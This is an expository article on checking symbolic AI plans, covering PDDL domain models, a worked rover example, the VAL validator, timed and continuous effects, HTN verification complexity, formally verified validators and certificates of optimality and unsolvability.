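# Checking, explaining and approving symbolic plans

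## Plans, domain models and four separate claims about a plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A program called a planner takes a description of the starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The result is a symbolic plan, in which each step has a name and a written description of what it requires and what it changes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control and search and rescue among the fields that now use planners.

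In such fields, someone often has to accept or refuse a machine-made plan. Before execution begins, that person can read the plan and the descriptions it is based on, run a checking program over both, and ask questions. But "Is this plan all right?" combines several questions, and a check that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

### States, actions and plans

The usual formalism goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built in 1971. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment; any fact missing from the set is false. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, define a planning task as

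Π = ⟨V, A, I, G⟩

where V is a finite set of possible facts, A a finite set of actions, I the initial state and G the goal, itself a set of facts. Each action *a* has four parts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it makes true add(*a*), the facts it makes false del(*a*), and a cost. An action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all of its preconditions, and applying it then produces the state

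*s*[*a*] = (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Applying an action removes the deleted facts from *s*, adds the new ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a precondition is missing from *s*, the result is undefined.

A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from I to a state that contains G. It is *valid* if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state contains G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is *optimal* if no other valid plan costs less. The definition of validity puts no condition on facts outside G in the last state.

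Researchers mostly write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott released it in 1998, and Fox and Long extended it to cover numbers and time in *PDDL2.1* (2003). A PDDL task has a domain description, or *domain model*, and a problem description. The domain model defines the actions, with variables in place of particular objects. The problem description gives the objects, the initial state and the goal, and one domain model can serve many problems. Fox and Long kept McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", meaning that the description should cover how the world behaves and leave out hints about how to search. Fox, Long and Magazzeni pointed out in *Explainable Planning* (2017) that, as a result, people who write a domain model need to know their own field but not how planners work. The same should hold for people who read one.

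### A rover that must fetch a sample

A rover stands at a base. It must fetch a sample from a crater and come back. Taking the sample costs 1, and the roads, all of which run both ways, are these:

| Road | Cost of one trip | State |
|---|---|---|
| base – ridge | 2 | open |
| ridge – crater | 2 | open |
| base – plain | 3 | open |
| plain – crater | 3 | open |
| base – crater | 3 | closed |

In PDDL the action of driving looks like this:

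```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?from)
                     (open ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from))
               (at ?to)
               (increase (total-cost) (cost ?from ?to))))
```

Question marks introduce variables. Replacing the first variable with *base* and the second with *ridge* gives the action "drive base ridge". This action requires the rover to be at the base and the road from base to ridge to be open. It deletes the fact that the rover is at the base, adds the fact that it is at the ridge, and raises the total cost by 2. The line about cost follows a convention from the 2008 International Planning Competition (IPC-2008), under which the total starts at zero, no action can lower it, and the planner's task is to minimise it. The convention keeps numbers out of preconditions. A modeller who wants to give the rover a limited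 battery can still represent a few charge levels as ordinary facts, as Fox and Long do with a vehicle's fuel (full, half, empty), or use the numeric conditions of PDDL2.1.

The problem description lists the rover's position and eight facts about open roads, since a two-way road needs one fact for each direction. The closed road has a cost in the model but no such fact, so no drive can use it. A second action, *sample*, requires the rover to be at the crater, adds the fact that it has the sample, and deletes nothing. The goal consists of two facts: the rover is at the base, and it has the sample. The best plan goes out and back by the ridge:

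```
drive base ridge      2
drive ridge crater    2
sample                1
drive crater ridge    2
drive ridge base      2
```

The total is 9. Going both ways by the plain would bring it to 13, and going by one route and returning by the other would bring it to 11. If the direct road were open, there would be a plan with a total of 7.

### Four claims that a person may want settled

Someone who has to approve the ridge plan may want assurance on any of four points:

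1. The plan is valid in the model.
2. No cheaper plan exists in the model.
3. The model matches the world.
4. The goal is what people want.

"The model" here means the domain model together with the initial state.

Validity is the easiest claim to settle, because the plan itself is sufficient evidence. A validator, of which VAL is the best known, steps through the plan from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions and checks that the goal holds at the end. This check doesn't require trust in the planner, and there is some reason not to trust it. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) reports that formal work has shown that even well-understood planning algorithms can produce incorrect plans.

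A validator can also add up the cost of a plan, but that doesn't show whether another plan has a lower cost. Proving that none does means accounting for every sequence of actions that the model allows. For the rover, a short argument is enough. Any valid plan must reach the crater, take the sample and return, and the lowest-cost open route between base and crater costs 4 each way. Such arguments rarely work for larger tasks, since a task with *n* facts has up to 2ⁿ states. For those tasks, the planner has to supply a certificate, a proof that an independent program can check. It also has to supply one when it reports that no plan exists. Dold and colleagues describe plan validation as routine, and the certification of optimality, as of 2025, as "still in its infancy".

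Neither check compares the model with the physical world. Fox and Long concede that any model of a physical system simplifies it, and the rover's model has no battery, clock or weather. A model can also contain mistakes. In a sample problem that Fox and Long print, a truck must drive from Rome to Paris, but the one fact that connects those cities for the truck misspells "accessible". The truck has fuel for only one trip, so the task has no solution without that fact. A syntax checker would catch this error because the domain does not declare the misspelled word, but it would not catch a correctly spelled fact that is false. Fox and colleagues describe such a case in a plan for an underwater inspection robot. The model contained a link between two waypoints, but at about time 215 of the mission the robot observed that the link did not exist. A validator would have passed the plan, which relied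 on that link at about time 401.

The model's accuracy therefore needs a different kind of check. *Proof-Carrying Plans* distinguishes verifying plans against a model from testing whether a domain description captures what experts know about the world. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, consider such work crucial to the safety of systems built on planners. Their tools search a domain model for behaviour that would break a stated safety property. This compares the model only with a written requirement, so somebody still has to compare it with the world.

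The goal can be wrong even when everything else is right. Suppose the operator enters only "the rover has the sample" and forgets the return. The lowest-cost plan then has three steps and a cost of 5, and it leaves the rover in the crater. This plan is valid and optimal, and the model may be perfectly accurate. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) define this fault in *Goal Alignment*. A stated goal G^H is misaligned with the person's real goal G* if some sequence of actions, run from the robot's initial state in the robot's domain model, ends in a state that contains G^H but not G*. The definition requires only that such a sequence exist. The full round trip is still a valid plan for the incomplete goal, and a planner might return it. But a planner that minimises cost will omit anything the goal doesn't require if that lowers the cost.

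No program can check by logic alone whether the stated goal matches the real one, because the real goal is not among its inputs. Asking "are you sure this is all you need?" does not help much. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a person asks a household robot for tea and gets tea made from stale leaves at the bottom of a cupboard. The person may have forgotten to specify good leaves, or may never have considered that the robot could use bad ones. No one would think to specify that tea needs water, either. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose starting from a plan that the person believes would work, simulating it using the person's own model of the robot, and asking the person which of the facts true at the end matter.

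The claims about the model can hold when those about the world don't, and vice versa. If a rockfall has blocked the road from ridge to crater since the survey, the ridge plan is still valid and optimal in the model, but the rover cannot drive it. If a crew has instead reopened the direct road, the ridge plan will work but is no longer optimal in the world. A validator would reject the better plan, which has a cost of 7, because the model doesn't record that the direct road is open.

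### Reading a plan before it runs

A symbolic plan exists in full before the first action. In classical planning, the basic setting defined above, the planner knows the world completely, only its actions change that world, and each action has exactly one outcome. A reader can therefore work out the state after any step. After the third step, for example, the rover is in the crater with the sample and has spent 5. The operator who left out the return trip could catch the mistake by noticing where the plan stops.

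An agent that chooses each step from learned weights takes in the current situation and outputs one move, without a written plan that someone could read. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and showed that it forms plans internally. To find these plans, they had to guess in advance what the network might represent, such as the direction in which it will next push a box off a given square. They then recorded 3,000 games and trained small classifiers to predict those directions from the network's activations. Drawn as arrows, the predictions often joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and altering the activations changed what the agent did. These routes are a statistical reconstruction of the agent's plan, and sometimes an arrow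 is missing.

Language models can write a plan but may not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models declare a plan and then act in an ordinary step-by-step loop with the plan in view. They counted a run as faithful if the model carried out every declared step in order, with extra actions allowed in between. Between 12% and 45% of runs were faithful on three benchmarks, and between 42% and 68% on a fourth. Models followed longer plans less often. For one model on a web-browsing benchmark, the share of faithful runs fell from about 32% for plans of four or five steps to 4% for plans of more than ten.

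Models appear to follow through on single decisions much more reliably than on whole plans. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that models playing simulated poker failed to carry out the decision they had just stated only 0.7% to 1.4% of the time. The mismatch seems to build up over many steps, though poker hands and web tasks are very different. Wang also found that a looser method of extracting the stated decision from free text raised the apparent mismatch rate to 22–26%, so some of the low figures for whole plans might also result from the rules for matching steps to actions.

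### Readable and understood

A plan lists the actions that will happen and their order. To understand the plan, a reader also needs to know why each action is there and why another would not have done as well, which the list does not show. Magazzeni (2019) made this point on a slide: "White-Box AI needs to be explained as well".

Fox and colleagues describe a plan for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step itself is easy to read, but its purpose is not obvious. It keeps the network within its thermal limits during the evening peak, when demand is too high to leave room for the change. Even short plans can be opaque. In another of their examples, a plan for two rovers has twelve steps. One rover performs eight of them, while the other only samples a rock and reports on it. The reasons are in the model and cannot be worked out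 from the twelve steps alone. The less busy rover cannot reach the place with the soil, and the other rover carries the only camera suited to the required photograph.

Size alone can also make a policy too hard to understand, even when every reason is written out. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reproduces an extract from a symbolic policy (a set of rules that picks a move for every situation) for the video game Pong. The extract has six nested comparisons of positions before its first command, "LEFT". Each comparison is clear, but the whole policy is too big for a person to take in.

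According to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), an optimal plan needs no explanation for a reader who has the same model as the planner and the same ability to reason over it. Most people who have to approve a plan will lack one or the other. A member of the rover team who remembers the direct road but hasn't heard that it is closed will see the five steps as a detour that costs 9 instead of 7. The plan doesn't show the closure, which is represented by the absence of two facts from the initial state.

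## Checking a plan by simulating it against the domain model

A validator only has to simulate a plan, not search for one, because the planner has already made every choice. Fox and Long point out that a plan without time or numbers is always practical to check, since it is finite and can be simulated from start to end.

### The algorithm, applied to the rover

The procedure has six steps:

1. Parse the domain model, the problem description and the plan.
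2. Check types: every action in the plan must exist in the domain model and have the right number and kinds of objects.
3. Take the initial state as the current state.
4. Test whether the current state satisfies the preconditions of the next action. If it does not, report a failure.
5. Apply the action's effects, including any changes to numbers. Return to step 4 until no actions are left.
6. Test whether the goal holds in the last state.

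The line "drive base" would fail at step 2, because driving takes two places. The ridge plan passes all six steps:

| Action | Preconditions tested | Position afterwards | Sample on board | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | – | base | no | 0 |
| drive base ridge | at base; base to ridge open | ridge | no | 2 |
| drive ridge crater | at ridge; ridge to crater open | crater | no | 4 |
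| sample | at crater | crater | yes | 5 |
| drive crater ridge | at crater; crater to ridge open | ridge | yes | 7 |
| drive ridge base | at ridge; ridge to base open | base | yes | 9 |

If we delete the second action, the rover drives to the ridge and the next action is "sample", which requires it to be at the crater. The validator reports the unsatisfied precondition, (at crater), and the plan fails.

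The documentation of the validator *VAL* describes an option to continue after a failure. If the simulation applies the effects of "sample" anyway, "drive crater ridge" fails too, because the rover is still at the ridge. The last drive then succeeds, and the simulation ends with the rover at the base and the sample on board. Both goal facts hold, although the rover never went to the crater, so a program that tested only the last state would accept this plan. A report can also list more failures than the plan has mistakes, since one missing step caused two failures here.

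### Where VAL came from

Drew McDermott wrote a simple validator for the original PDDL, but it accepted only plans that were simple sequences of actions. The third International Planning Competition, in 2002, introduced PDDL2.1, which included numbers and timed actions. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that the entrants' planners produced over 5,000 plans, far too many to check by hand. A program called VAL checked them, and competitors also used it to debug their planners.

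Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, argue that a validator is useful partly because few people read a formal language definition in full detail, but anyone can run a test case and see whether the result is what they expected. A shared validator also exposes disagreements between planners about which plans are valid. These can arise even between planners that have been proved correct, because each proof depends on how the planner's developers understood PDDL.

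### Actions that take time

In PDDL2.1 an action can have a duration. The modeller must then specify whether each condition has to hold at the start, at the end or throughout, and whether each effect happens at the start or at the end. Suppose the drive from ridge to crater takes 20 minutes. The rover must be at the ridge at the start, and the road must be open throughout. The rover stops being at the ridge when the drive starts and is at the crater only when the drive ends, so it has no location in the model during the drive.

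To check a plan with timed actions, a validator first converts it into one without durations. It replaces each timed action with an instantaneous start action and an instantaneous end action. For conditions that must hold throughout a timed action, it inserts checking actions, which have preconditions but no effects. It places one check halfway between each pair of successive events in the plan while the timed action runs. As long as all change comes in steps, nothing changes between those events, so one check per gap is enough.

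Suppose the rover leaves the ridge at minute 20 and the problem description includes a road closure at minute 30. The check halfway between minutes 20 and 30 passes, but the one between minutes 30 and 40 fails, so the plan is invalid even though the road was open when the rover set off. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) criticises this definition of validity for being too close to an algorithm, and gives a more abstract one as the basis for a formally verified validator.

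Timed actions can overlap, but they must not interfere with each other at any single moment. Fox and Long call their rule "no moving targets": if one action changes a fact, another action at the same moment may not rely on it. For two simultaneous actions *a* and *b*, the rule requires

pre(*a*) ∩ (add(*b*) ∪ del(*b*)) = ∅
pre(*b*) ∩ (add(*a*) ∪ del(*a*)) = ∅
add(*a*) ∩ del(*b*) = add(*b*) ∩ del(*a*) = ∅

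where pre now stands for all the facts that a precondition mentions. Numbers follow a similar rule, except that two actions may both add to or subtract from the same number, since the order makes no difference.

The rule excludes some plans that look harmless. Suppose action *a* requires P, deletes it and adds Q, while action *b* requires "P or Q". Fox and Long don't allow *a* and *b* to happen at the same time, even though one of the two facts seems to be true at every moment. They argue that no action should depend on a value at the instant it changes, and that testing every possible order of simultaneous actions would take too long.

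A planner therefore has to leave a small gap between conflicting actions. *VAL* treats actions as simultaneous if they are closer together than a set tolerance, which is 0.01 time units by default, or 36 seconds in a model whose time unit is an hour. Whoever runs the check should make sure the tolerance suits the equipment that will carry out the plan.

### Quantities that change continuously

Fuel, charge and temperature change gradually, but modellers often approximate the change with a single step. In Fox and Long's rover model, for example, the battery loses all the energy for a trip at the moment of departure, so no other activity can use that energy during the trip.

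Howey and Long describe a case where modelling continuous change as discrete steps doesn't work. A generator starts with a full tank of 60 units of fuel and must run for 100 time units, using 1 unit of fuel per time unit. It needs refuelling while it runs, from two tanks of 25 units each, without overflowing. If the model subtracts all the fuel at the start, there seems to be room for a whole 25-unit tank immediately. If it subtracts the fuel at the end, the generator seems to be full the whole time.

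The model therefore has to describe the fuel level at every moment. Fuel runs out of the first tank quickly and then more slowly, at a rate of 2 − 0.08*t*, where *t* is the time since refuelling began. The tank is empty after 25 time units. Suppose refuelling begins when the generator has run for 5 time units and holds 55 units of fuel. Because the generator is also using 1 unit per time unit, its fuel level is

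V(*t*) = 55 + *t* − 0.04*t*²

The generator doesn't overflow if V(*t*) ≤ 60 throughout, which is the same as

0.04*t*² − *t* + 5 ≥ 0 for 0 < *t* < 25

At *t* = 0 the left side is 5, and at *t* = 25 it is 5 again, so a check of the two end points finds nothing wrong. But the expression has roots at

*t* = (1 ± √0.2) / 0.08 ≈ 6.91 and 18.09

and is negative between them. The fuel level peaks at 61.25 when *t* = 12.5, which is above the generator's capacity. If refuelling begins 1.25 time units later, the peak is exactly 60 and the condition holds.

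A check halfway through would have caught this overflow, because the peak is there, but it would miss others. Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0, which must hold for *t* between 0 and 3. The left side is 1 at the start, about 1.56 halfway through and 73 at the end, but it is negative for *t* between about 0.34 and 1.31.

VAL therefore looks for roots. A continuous quantity cannot change from positive to negative without passing through zero, so if it is positive somewhere in an interval and has no root there, it is positive throughout. If VAL missed a root, it could accept an invalid plan. For polynomials, VAL uses a method based on Descartes' rule of signs, which relates the number of positive roots to the sign changes among the coefficients. The method is guaranteed to find every root in the interval if none is repeated, so VAL first converts the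 polynomial into one with the same roots but no repetitions.

Before it can look for roots, VAL has to work out how each quantity depends on time. The model gives only rates of change, in the form

d*f*ᵢ/d*t* = *g*ᵢ(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ)

where *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the changing quantities. Howey and Long prove that every quantity is a polynomial in *t* under two conditions. The rates may use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, without dividing by a changing quantity. And no quantity's rate may depend on the quantity itself, either directly or through others. A car with constant acceleration meets both conditions, because its speed depends on its acceleration and its distance depends on its speed, with no loop. The equation d*f*/d*t* = *f* has a loop, and its solution is an exponential function.

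The developers later extended VAL to handle certain exponential functions and to solve some other equations numerically. If a condition is still too complex to verify, VAL has an option to assume that it holds and continue. The plan is then valid only if all the assumed conditions hold, which a person has to check separately.

### From a failed precondition to a repair

By default VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A more detailed mode identifies the action that failed and lists what would have to be different for its precondition to hold. VAL derives this advice from the structure of the precondition:

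- If a required fact is false, the advice is to make it true.
- If a precondition has several parts that must all hold, the advice lists every part that doesn't.
- If any one of several alternatives would do, the advice offers a choice.
- If a precondition forbids a fact that is true, the advice is to make it false.

For the rover plan with the missing step, the advice would be to make (at crater) true before "sample". Advice of this kind identifies only the facts that must hold, so somebody still has to choose the actions that bring them about, such as which road to take.

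VAL's advice can be logically correct but useless. In an example from the documentation, Bob may review a book if he has it and it is open, or if it is not worth reading. Bob has the book, which is worth reading, but it is closed. VAL's advice is to make either "the book is open" true or "the book is worth reading" false. Only a person, or another program with a list of the available actions, can identify opening the book as the sensible choice.

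### The Beagle 2 lander

Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, connected VAL to a tool that people use to write spacecraft plans. Their test case was Beagle 2, a small Mars lander with a camera and a microscope on a jointed arm. The lander was lost in December 2003, but its operations team had already described its activities in a form close to PDDL2.1. The model grew from just over 50 actions to nearly 70.

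In the example, an operator wants to examine a rock named "peanuts". The plan starts power generation, moves the arm to a close-up position, takes a stereo picture at second 1400 and starts a long series of microscope images at second 3550. The microscope images require the microscope to be in focus and the arm to be at the rock, and VAL found that the plan met neither condition. Only one action in the model could focus the microscope, so the repair tool added it. The tool also proposed moving the arm to the rock at second 3349.

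This repair was also faulty, because the new focusing step began at second 1567, long before the new arm movement. In the next round, the tool shifted the arm movement earlier, to second 1366, but this clashed with the stereo picture, during which the arm must stay still. In the third round, the tool moved the picture 99 seconds earlier and delayed the arm movement and both microscope steps by 66 seconds. The resulting plan passed validation.

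The tool could have run these rounds automatically, but Howey and colleagues made it stop after each one so that the operator could follow the repairs and accept, reject or change them individually. The example suggests that this review matters, because closing the two gaps in the operator's plan also changed the times of the picture and the microscope images, which the operator might have chosen for reasons outside the model. Still, they did not regard this division of labour as permanent. They wrote that they were aiming for "the least human input" and saw shared planning as a way for people to learn to trust automatic planners.

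They then tested the final plan with the battery almost at its minimum charge. The plan failed because the instruments used more power early in the day than the solar panels produced, and the charge fell below the permitted level. VAL could report the intervals when this happened and graph the charge. The remedy was to move all the activities later in the day, which the repair tool couldn't yet do.

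### Events that the plan doesn't list

Some changes follow from an action without being actions themselves. If someone leaves a tap running, the bath fills and eventually overflows. PDDL+, an extension of PDDL, describes such changes as *processes*, which run for as long as their conditions hold, and *events*, which happen when their conditions become true. A plan doesn't list processes or events, so the validator has to work out which occur and when.

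In *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) explain how VAL handles exogenous events. Between one action and the next, VAL finds the earliest event that would occur. It updates all changing quantities to that moment, tests the conditions that must hold throughout, and applies the event. It then searches again from there, because the event may have started or stopped something else. After an event occurs, its conditions must become false before it can occur again. Without this rule, a flood event would recur at every instant while a bath was overfull.

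In one example, a plan has to drain a tank almost completely without letting it run dry. The plan opens a valve, increases the flow and begins to reduce it at time 86. That is too late, and the simulation triggers an event called "dry-tank", which is not part of the plan. Reducing the flow slightly earlier prevents this event.

The number of possible events can be very large. An event with four parameters, each of which could be any of 25 objects, has 390,625 versions. VAL reduces the work by considering only events whose conditions involve something that has just changed. If a model produces infinitely many events in a finite time, as a bouncing ball can when its bounces get shorter and shorter, VAL may fail unpredictably or never stop. Howey and colleagues advise modellers to avoid such cases.

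Scala, Percassi and Vallati (2026) present *PPS*, a simulator that takes a simpler approach. They say that few tools exist for checking PDDL+ plans. Their program advances time in fixed steps, 1.0 time units long by default, and works out the effects of actions, events and processes at each step. It stops at the first action that is not applicable, lists the unmet goals and estimates how far the plan is from reaching them. In a railway example, a train movement fails at time 290. The program can also print the complete state at every step, which helps in finding mistakes in a model, but it doesn't yet suggest repairs.

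With fixed time steps, a plan's validity can depend on the step length. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (2026) defines a valid plan relative to a chosen step δ, with every action at a multiple of δ. A long step can miss a violation. A program that tested *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0 only at *t* = 0, 1.5 and 3 would find it true each time, although it is false for almost a third of the interval. PPS lets users choose the step, so they can repeat a check with a shorter one.

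### Plans that must follow a hierarchy

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the model also contains larger tasks and *methods* for breaking them down. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that can reach another floor by either the stairs or the lift. A plan is valid only if the methods can produce it from the initial task. If the rover's only method for returning from the crater uses the ridge, a plan that returns by the plain is invalid, even though the rover gets home with the sample.

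A list of actions doesn't show which methods produced it, so the validator has to find a suitable breakdown. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-complete even when the actions have no preconditions or effects, which means the simulation cannot fail.

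Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some set of *k* nodes in a graph touches every edge. Take a graph with five nodes and six edges, and let *k* be 3. The plan to be checked has 30 actions, six identical ones for each node. The initial task breaks down into three kinds of smaller task:

- Two "not chosen" tasks, each of which becomes all six actions of a single node.
- Six edge tasks, one per edge, each of which becomes one action of a node at either end of that edge.
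- Twelve filler tasks, each of which becomes any one action.

The "not chosen" tasks use up all the actions of two nodes. The edge tasks must then use the other three nodes, which is possible only if those three touch every edge. A validator that could always find the breakdown quickly could therefore solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

The problem is easier if every method puts its tasks in a fixed order. Checking a plan is then like parsing a sentence with a grammar, which takes polynomial time. Checking can also be easier if the planner reports the methods it used, as the 2020 planning competition required. But the report has to identify which action came from which task. Behnke and colleagues showed that matching the actions to the tasks is NP-complete if the planner supplies only the list of methods.

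Those results apply to models in which all the variables have been replaced by particular objects. This replacement can make a model enormous, and VAL avoids it for ordinary plans. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, studied hierarchical models that keep their variables. Relative to the size of these more compact models, verification is harder. It is EXPTIME-complete in general, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. If every method breaks its task into at least one smaller task, verification is only PSPACE-complete, which means that a polynomial amount of memory is enough. In the 2023 planning competition, 11 of the 24 domains with fully ordered methods and 8 of the 11 with partly ordered methods met that condition.

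## Checking the validator, and checking claims that a plan is cheapest or that none exists

A second program that checks a planner's output adds assurance only if people have more reason to trust it than the planner, usually because it is simpler. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* argues that a validator should be easier to inspect than a planner, and so less likely to contain mistakes. The simulation of the rover plan is easy to inspect, but VAL is more complex because it also solves differential equations, looks for the roots of polynomials and works out which events will occur. It is written in C++, with optimisations that make it hard to see whether the code matches the definition of PDDL.

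### Bugs in VAL and INVAL

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018), Abdulaziz and Lammich compared VAL with INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote in Common Lisp. INVAL runs much more slowly than VAL because Haslum wanted its code to stay close to the definition of PDDL. VAL crashed on 111 plans for problems from past planning competitions. Those plans were probably all valid, because INVAL accepted exactly 111 more plans than VAL did.

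Another bug made VAL accept incorrect plans, which is worse than crashing because a crash is visible. If an action required the fact (P OA OB) and the state contained only (P O AOB), VAL treated the precondition as satisfied. Both lists of objects read "OAOB" without the space, so VAL may have joined the names before comparing them. If so, it would also treat an open road from place *aa* to place *b* as an open road from *a* to *ab*.

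VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions. With its type checker switched on, INVAL ran forever if the types in a domain model formed a cycle, for example if every rover was a vehicle and every vehicle was a rover.

The competition problems had not exposed the false acceptances or the endless loop. Abdulaziz and Lammich found them with other examples and reported them to the bug trackers. Versions later than the ones they tested may behave differently.

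### Proving a validator correct

A proof can cover every domain model and every plan, whereas tests cover only the cases someone thinks of trying. Abdulaziz and Lammich built a third validator and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover. An Isabelle user writes definitions and the main steps of a proof, and the program fills in the details. A small core, the kernel, checks every inference, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can make a proof fail but cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

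They began by defining validity without regard to speed. Write path(*M*, π, *M′*) for the claim that the action sequence π leads from state *M* to state *M′*. Two rules define it:

path(*M*, [ ], *M′*) ⇔ *M* = *M′*
path(*M*, *a* followed by π, *M′*) ⇔ pre(*a*) holds in *M*, and path(*M*[*a*], π, *M′*)

A plan is valid if it leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, and if every action has arguments of the right types.

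Some of the definitions use abstract sets, so a computer cannot run them directly. Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore replaced the sets with efficient data structures, such as search trees, and proved that the replacements never change the verdict. Isabelle then generated an executable program. The final theorem is that this program accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid, which rules out both false acceptances and false rejections.

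Someone who wants to trust this validator can read the definitions and ignore the optimised code. The definitions are also much shorter than the corresponding parts of the older validators:

| Lines of code for | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| Testing whether an action is applicable | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| "Plan is valid" | 224 | 163 | 50 |

The comparison is only indicative, since the three support different features, although Abdulaziz and Lammich tried to count only the lines for basic ones.

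The proof does not cover the parser, which could misread a file, or the command-line program, which could pass on the wrong file or display the wrong result. The definitions could also fail to express what the designers of PDDL meant. To make this less likely, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved several theorems about the definitions, including that a correctly typed plan never produces a badly formed state and that their account of actions agrees with one Vladimir Lifschitz published in the 1980s.

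Even so, a proof cannot settle what an ambiguous language means. VAL and INVAL accept a problem description that declares a type with an empty list of objects. The verified validator follows a published grammar that requires at least one object, so it accepted one fewer plan than the others in a woodworking domain.

Verified programs are often slow. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart. Their own verified validator is much faster than INVAL and roughly comparable in speed to VAL. In the domain where INVAL had its longest check, the verified validator's slowest check took about two and a half times as long as VAL's, and INVAL's took nearly 40 times as long as the verified validator's.

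*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* extended this work to timed actions in 2022. Its definition of validity requires each running action's conditions to hold in the state between one event and the next. An Isabelle proof shows that this definition is equivalent to Fox and Long's method of inserting checking actions, and that the checks can go anywhere between the events.

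This validator calculates with exact fractions, so it doesn't need VAL's tolerance setting, which can cause VAL to reject valid plans when set too large. But it will accept two conflicting actions a billionth of a second apart, even if the equipment can't keep to such a schedule. On plans from the 2014 competition domains, the verified validator always gave the same result as VAL. It was slower, but never took more than a second. It doesn't support numeric quantities, so it couldn't check the fuel level of the generator described earlier.

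### Why optimality is harder to check than validity

A plan is evidence of its own validity, but claims of optimality and unsolvability need separate certificates. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that these certificates can be exponentially long in the size of the task unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are the same, and most complexity theorists believe they are different. Deciding that a classical planning task has no plan is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. If every unsolvable task had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, this problem would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE. Plans can also be very long, but they usually aren't.

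Checking a certificate may therefore take as long as finding the answer did, as *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) notes. One alternative is to verify all or part of the planner itself. The paper presents a verified encoder, which translates a planning task into a logical formula for another program to solve. The encoder was about ten times slower than Madagascar, an unverified planner that uses the same kind of translation.

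### Proving that the rover plan is the cheapest

A certificate can be much shorter than a list of all possible plans if it describes many situations at once. The usual tool is an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that no action can destroy. To prove that no plan costs less than a bound *B*, Dold and colleagues use a property φ(*s*, *c*) of a state *s* and the cost *c* spent so far. It must meet three conditions:

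1. φ(I, 0) holds, where I is the initial state.
2. If φ(*s*, *c*) holds and action *a* is applicable in *s*, then φ(*s*[*a*], *c* + cost(*a*)) holds.
3. If φ(*s*, *c*) holds and *s* is a goal state, then *c* ≥ *B*.

The first two conditions guarantee that φ holds after every step of every possible plan. By the third, any plan that reaches the goal has then cost at least *B*. (Strictly, the second condition only has to cover actions that keep the total below *B*.)

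For the rover, *B* is 9. Let φ be the property that the rover is in exactly one place, the open roads are those in the problem description, and the cost so far is at least the figure in this table:

| Position | Without the sample | With the sample |
|---|---|---|
| base | 0 | 9 |
| ridge | 2 | 7 |
| plain | 3 | 8 |
| crater | 4 | 5 |

The rover starts at the base without the sample and has spent nothing, so the first condition holds. The only goal state is "at the base with the sample", where the table's minimum is 9, so the third condition holds too.

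The second condition takes 18 checks, one for each action in each situation where it is possible. The rover can make eight drives along open roads, each with or without the sample, and can take a sample in the crater whether or not it already has one. Driving from the ridge to the crater without the sample, for instance, raises the minimum from 2 to 4, which equals the table's figure for the new situation. With the sample, driving to the base raises the minimum from 7 to 9 from the ridge and from 8 to 11 from the plain, and the table's figure is 9. None of the 18 actions leads to a cost below the figure for the new situation, so no plan costs less than 9.

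The figures don't have to be the true minimum costs. If we lower the two figures for the plain from 3 and 8 to 1 and 6, all the conditions still hold. A planner can use rough estimates where they are good enough, which helps keep certificates short. But changing the model can invalidate the certificate. If someone adds the direct road between base and crater, the rover can reach the crater at a cost of 3, which is below the table's minimum of 4, so the certificate fails.

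### Proving that no plan exists

The same argument, without costs, can show that a task has no plan. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) defines a certificate as a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of. Such a set exists exactly when the task has no plan. If there is no plan, the set of all reachable states qualifies. If there is a plan, the set would have to contain every state the plan passes through, including the goal state.

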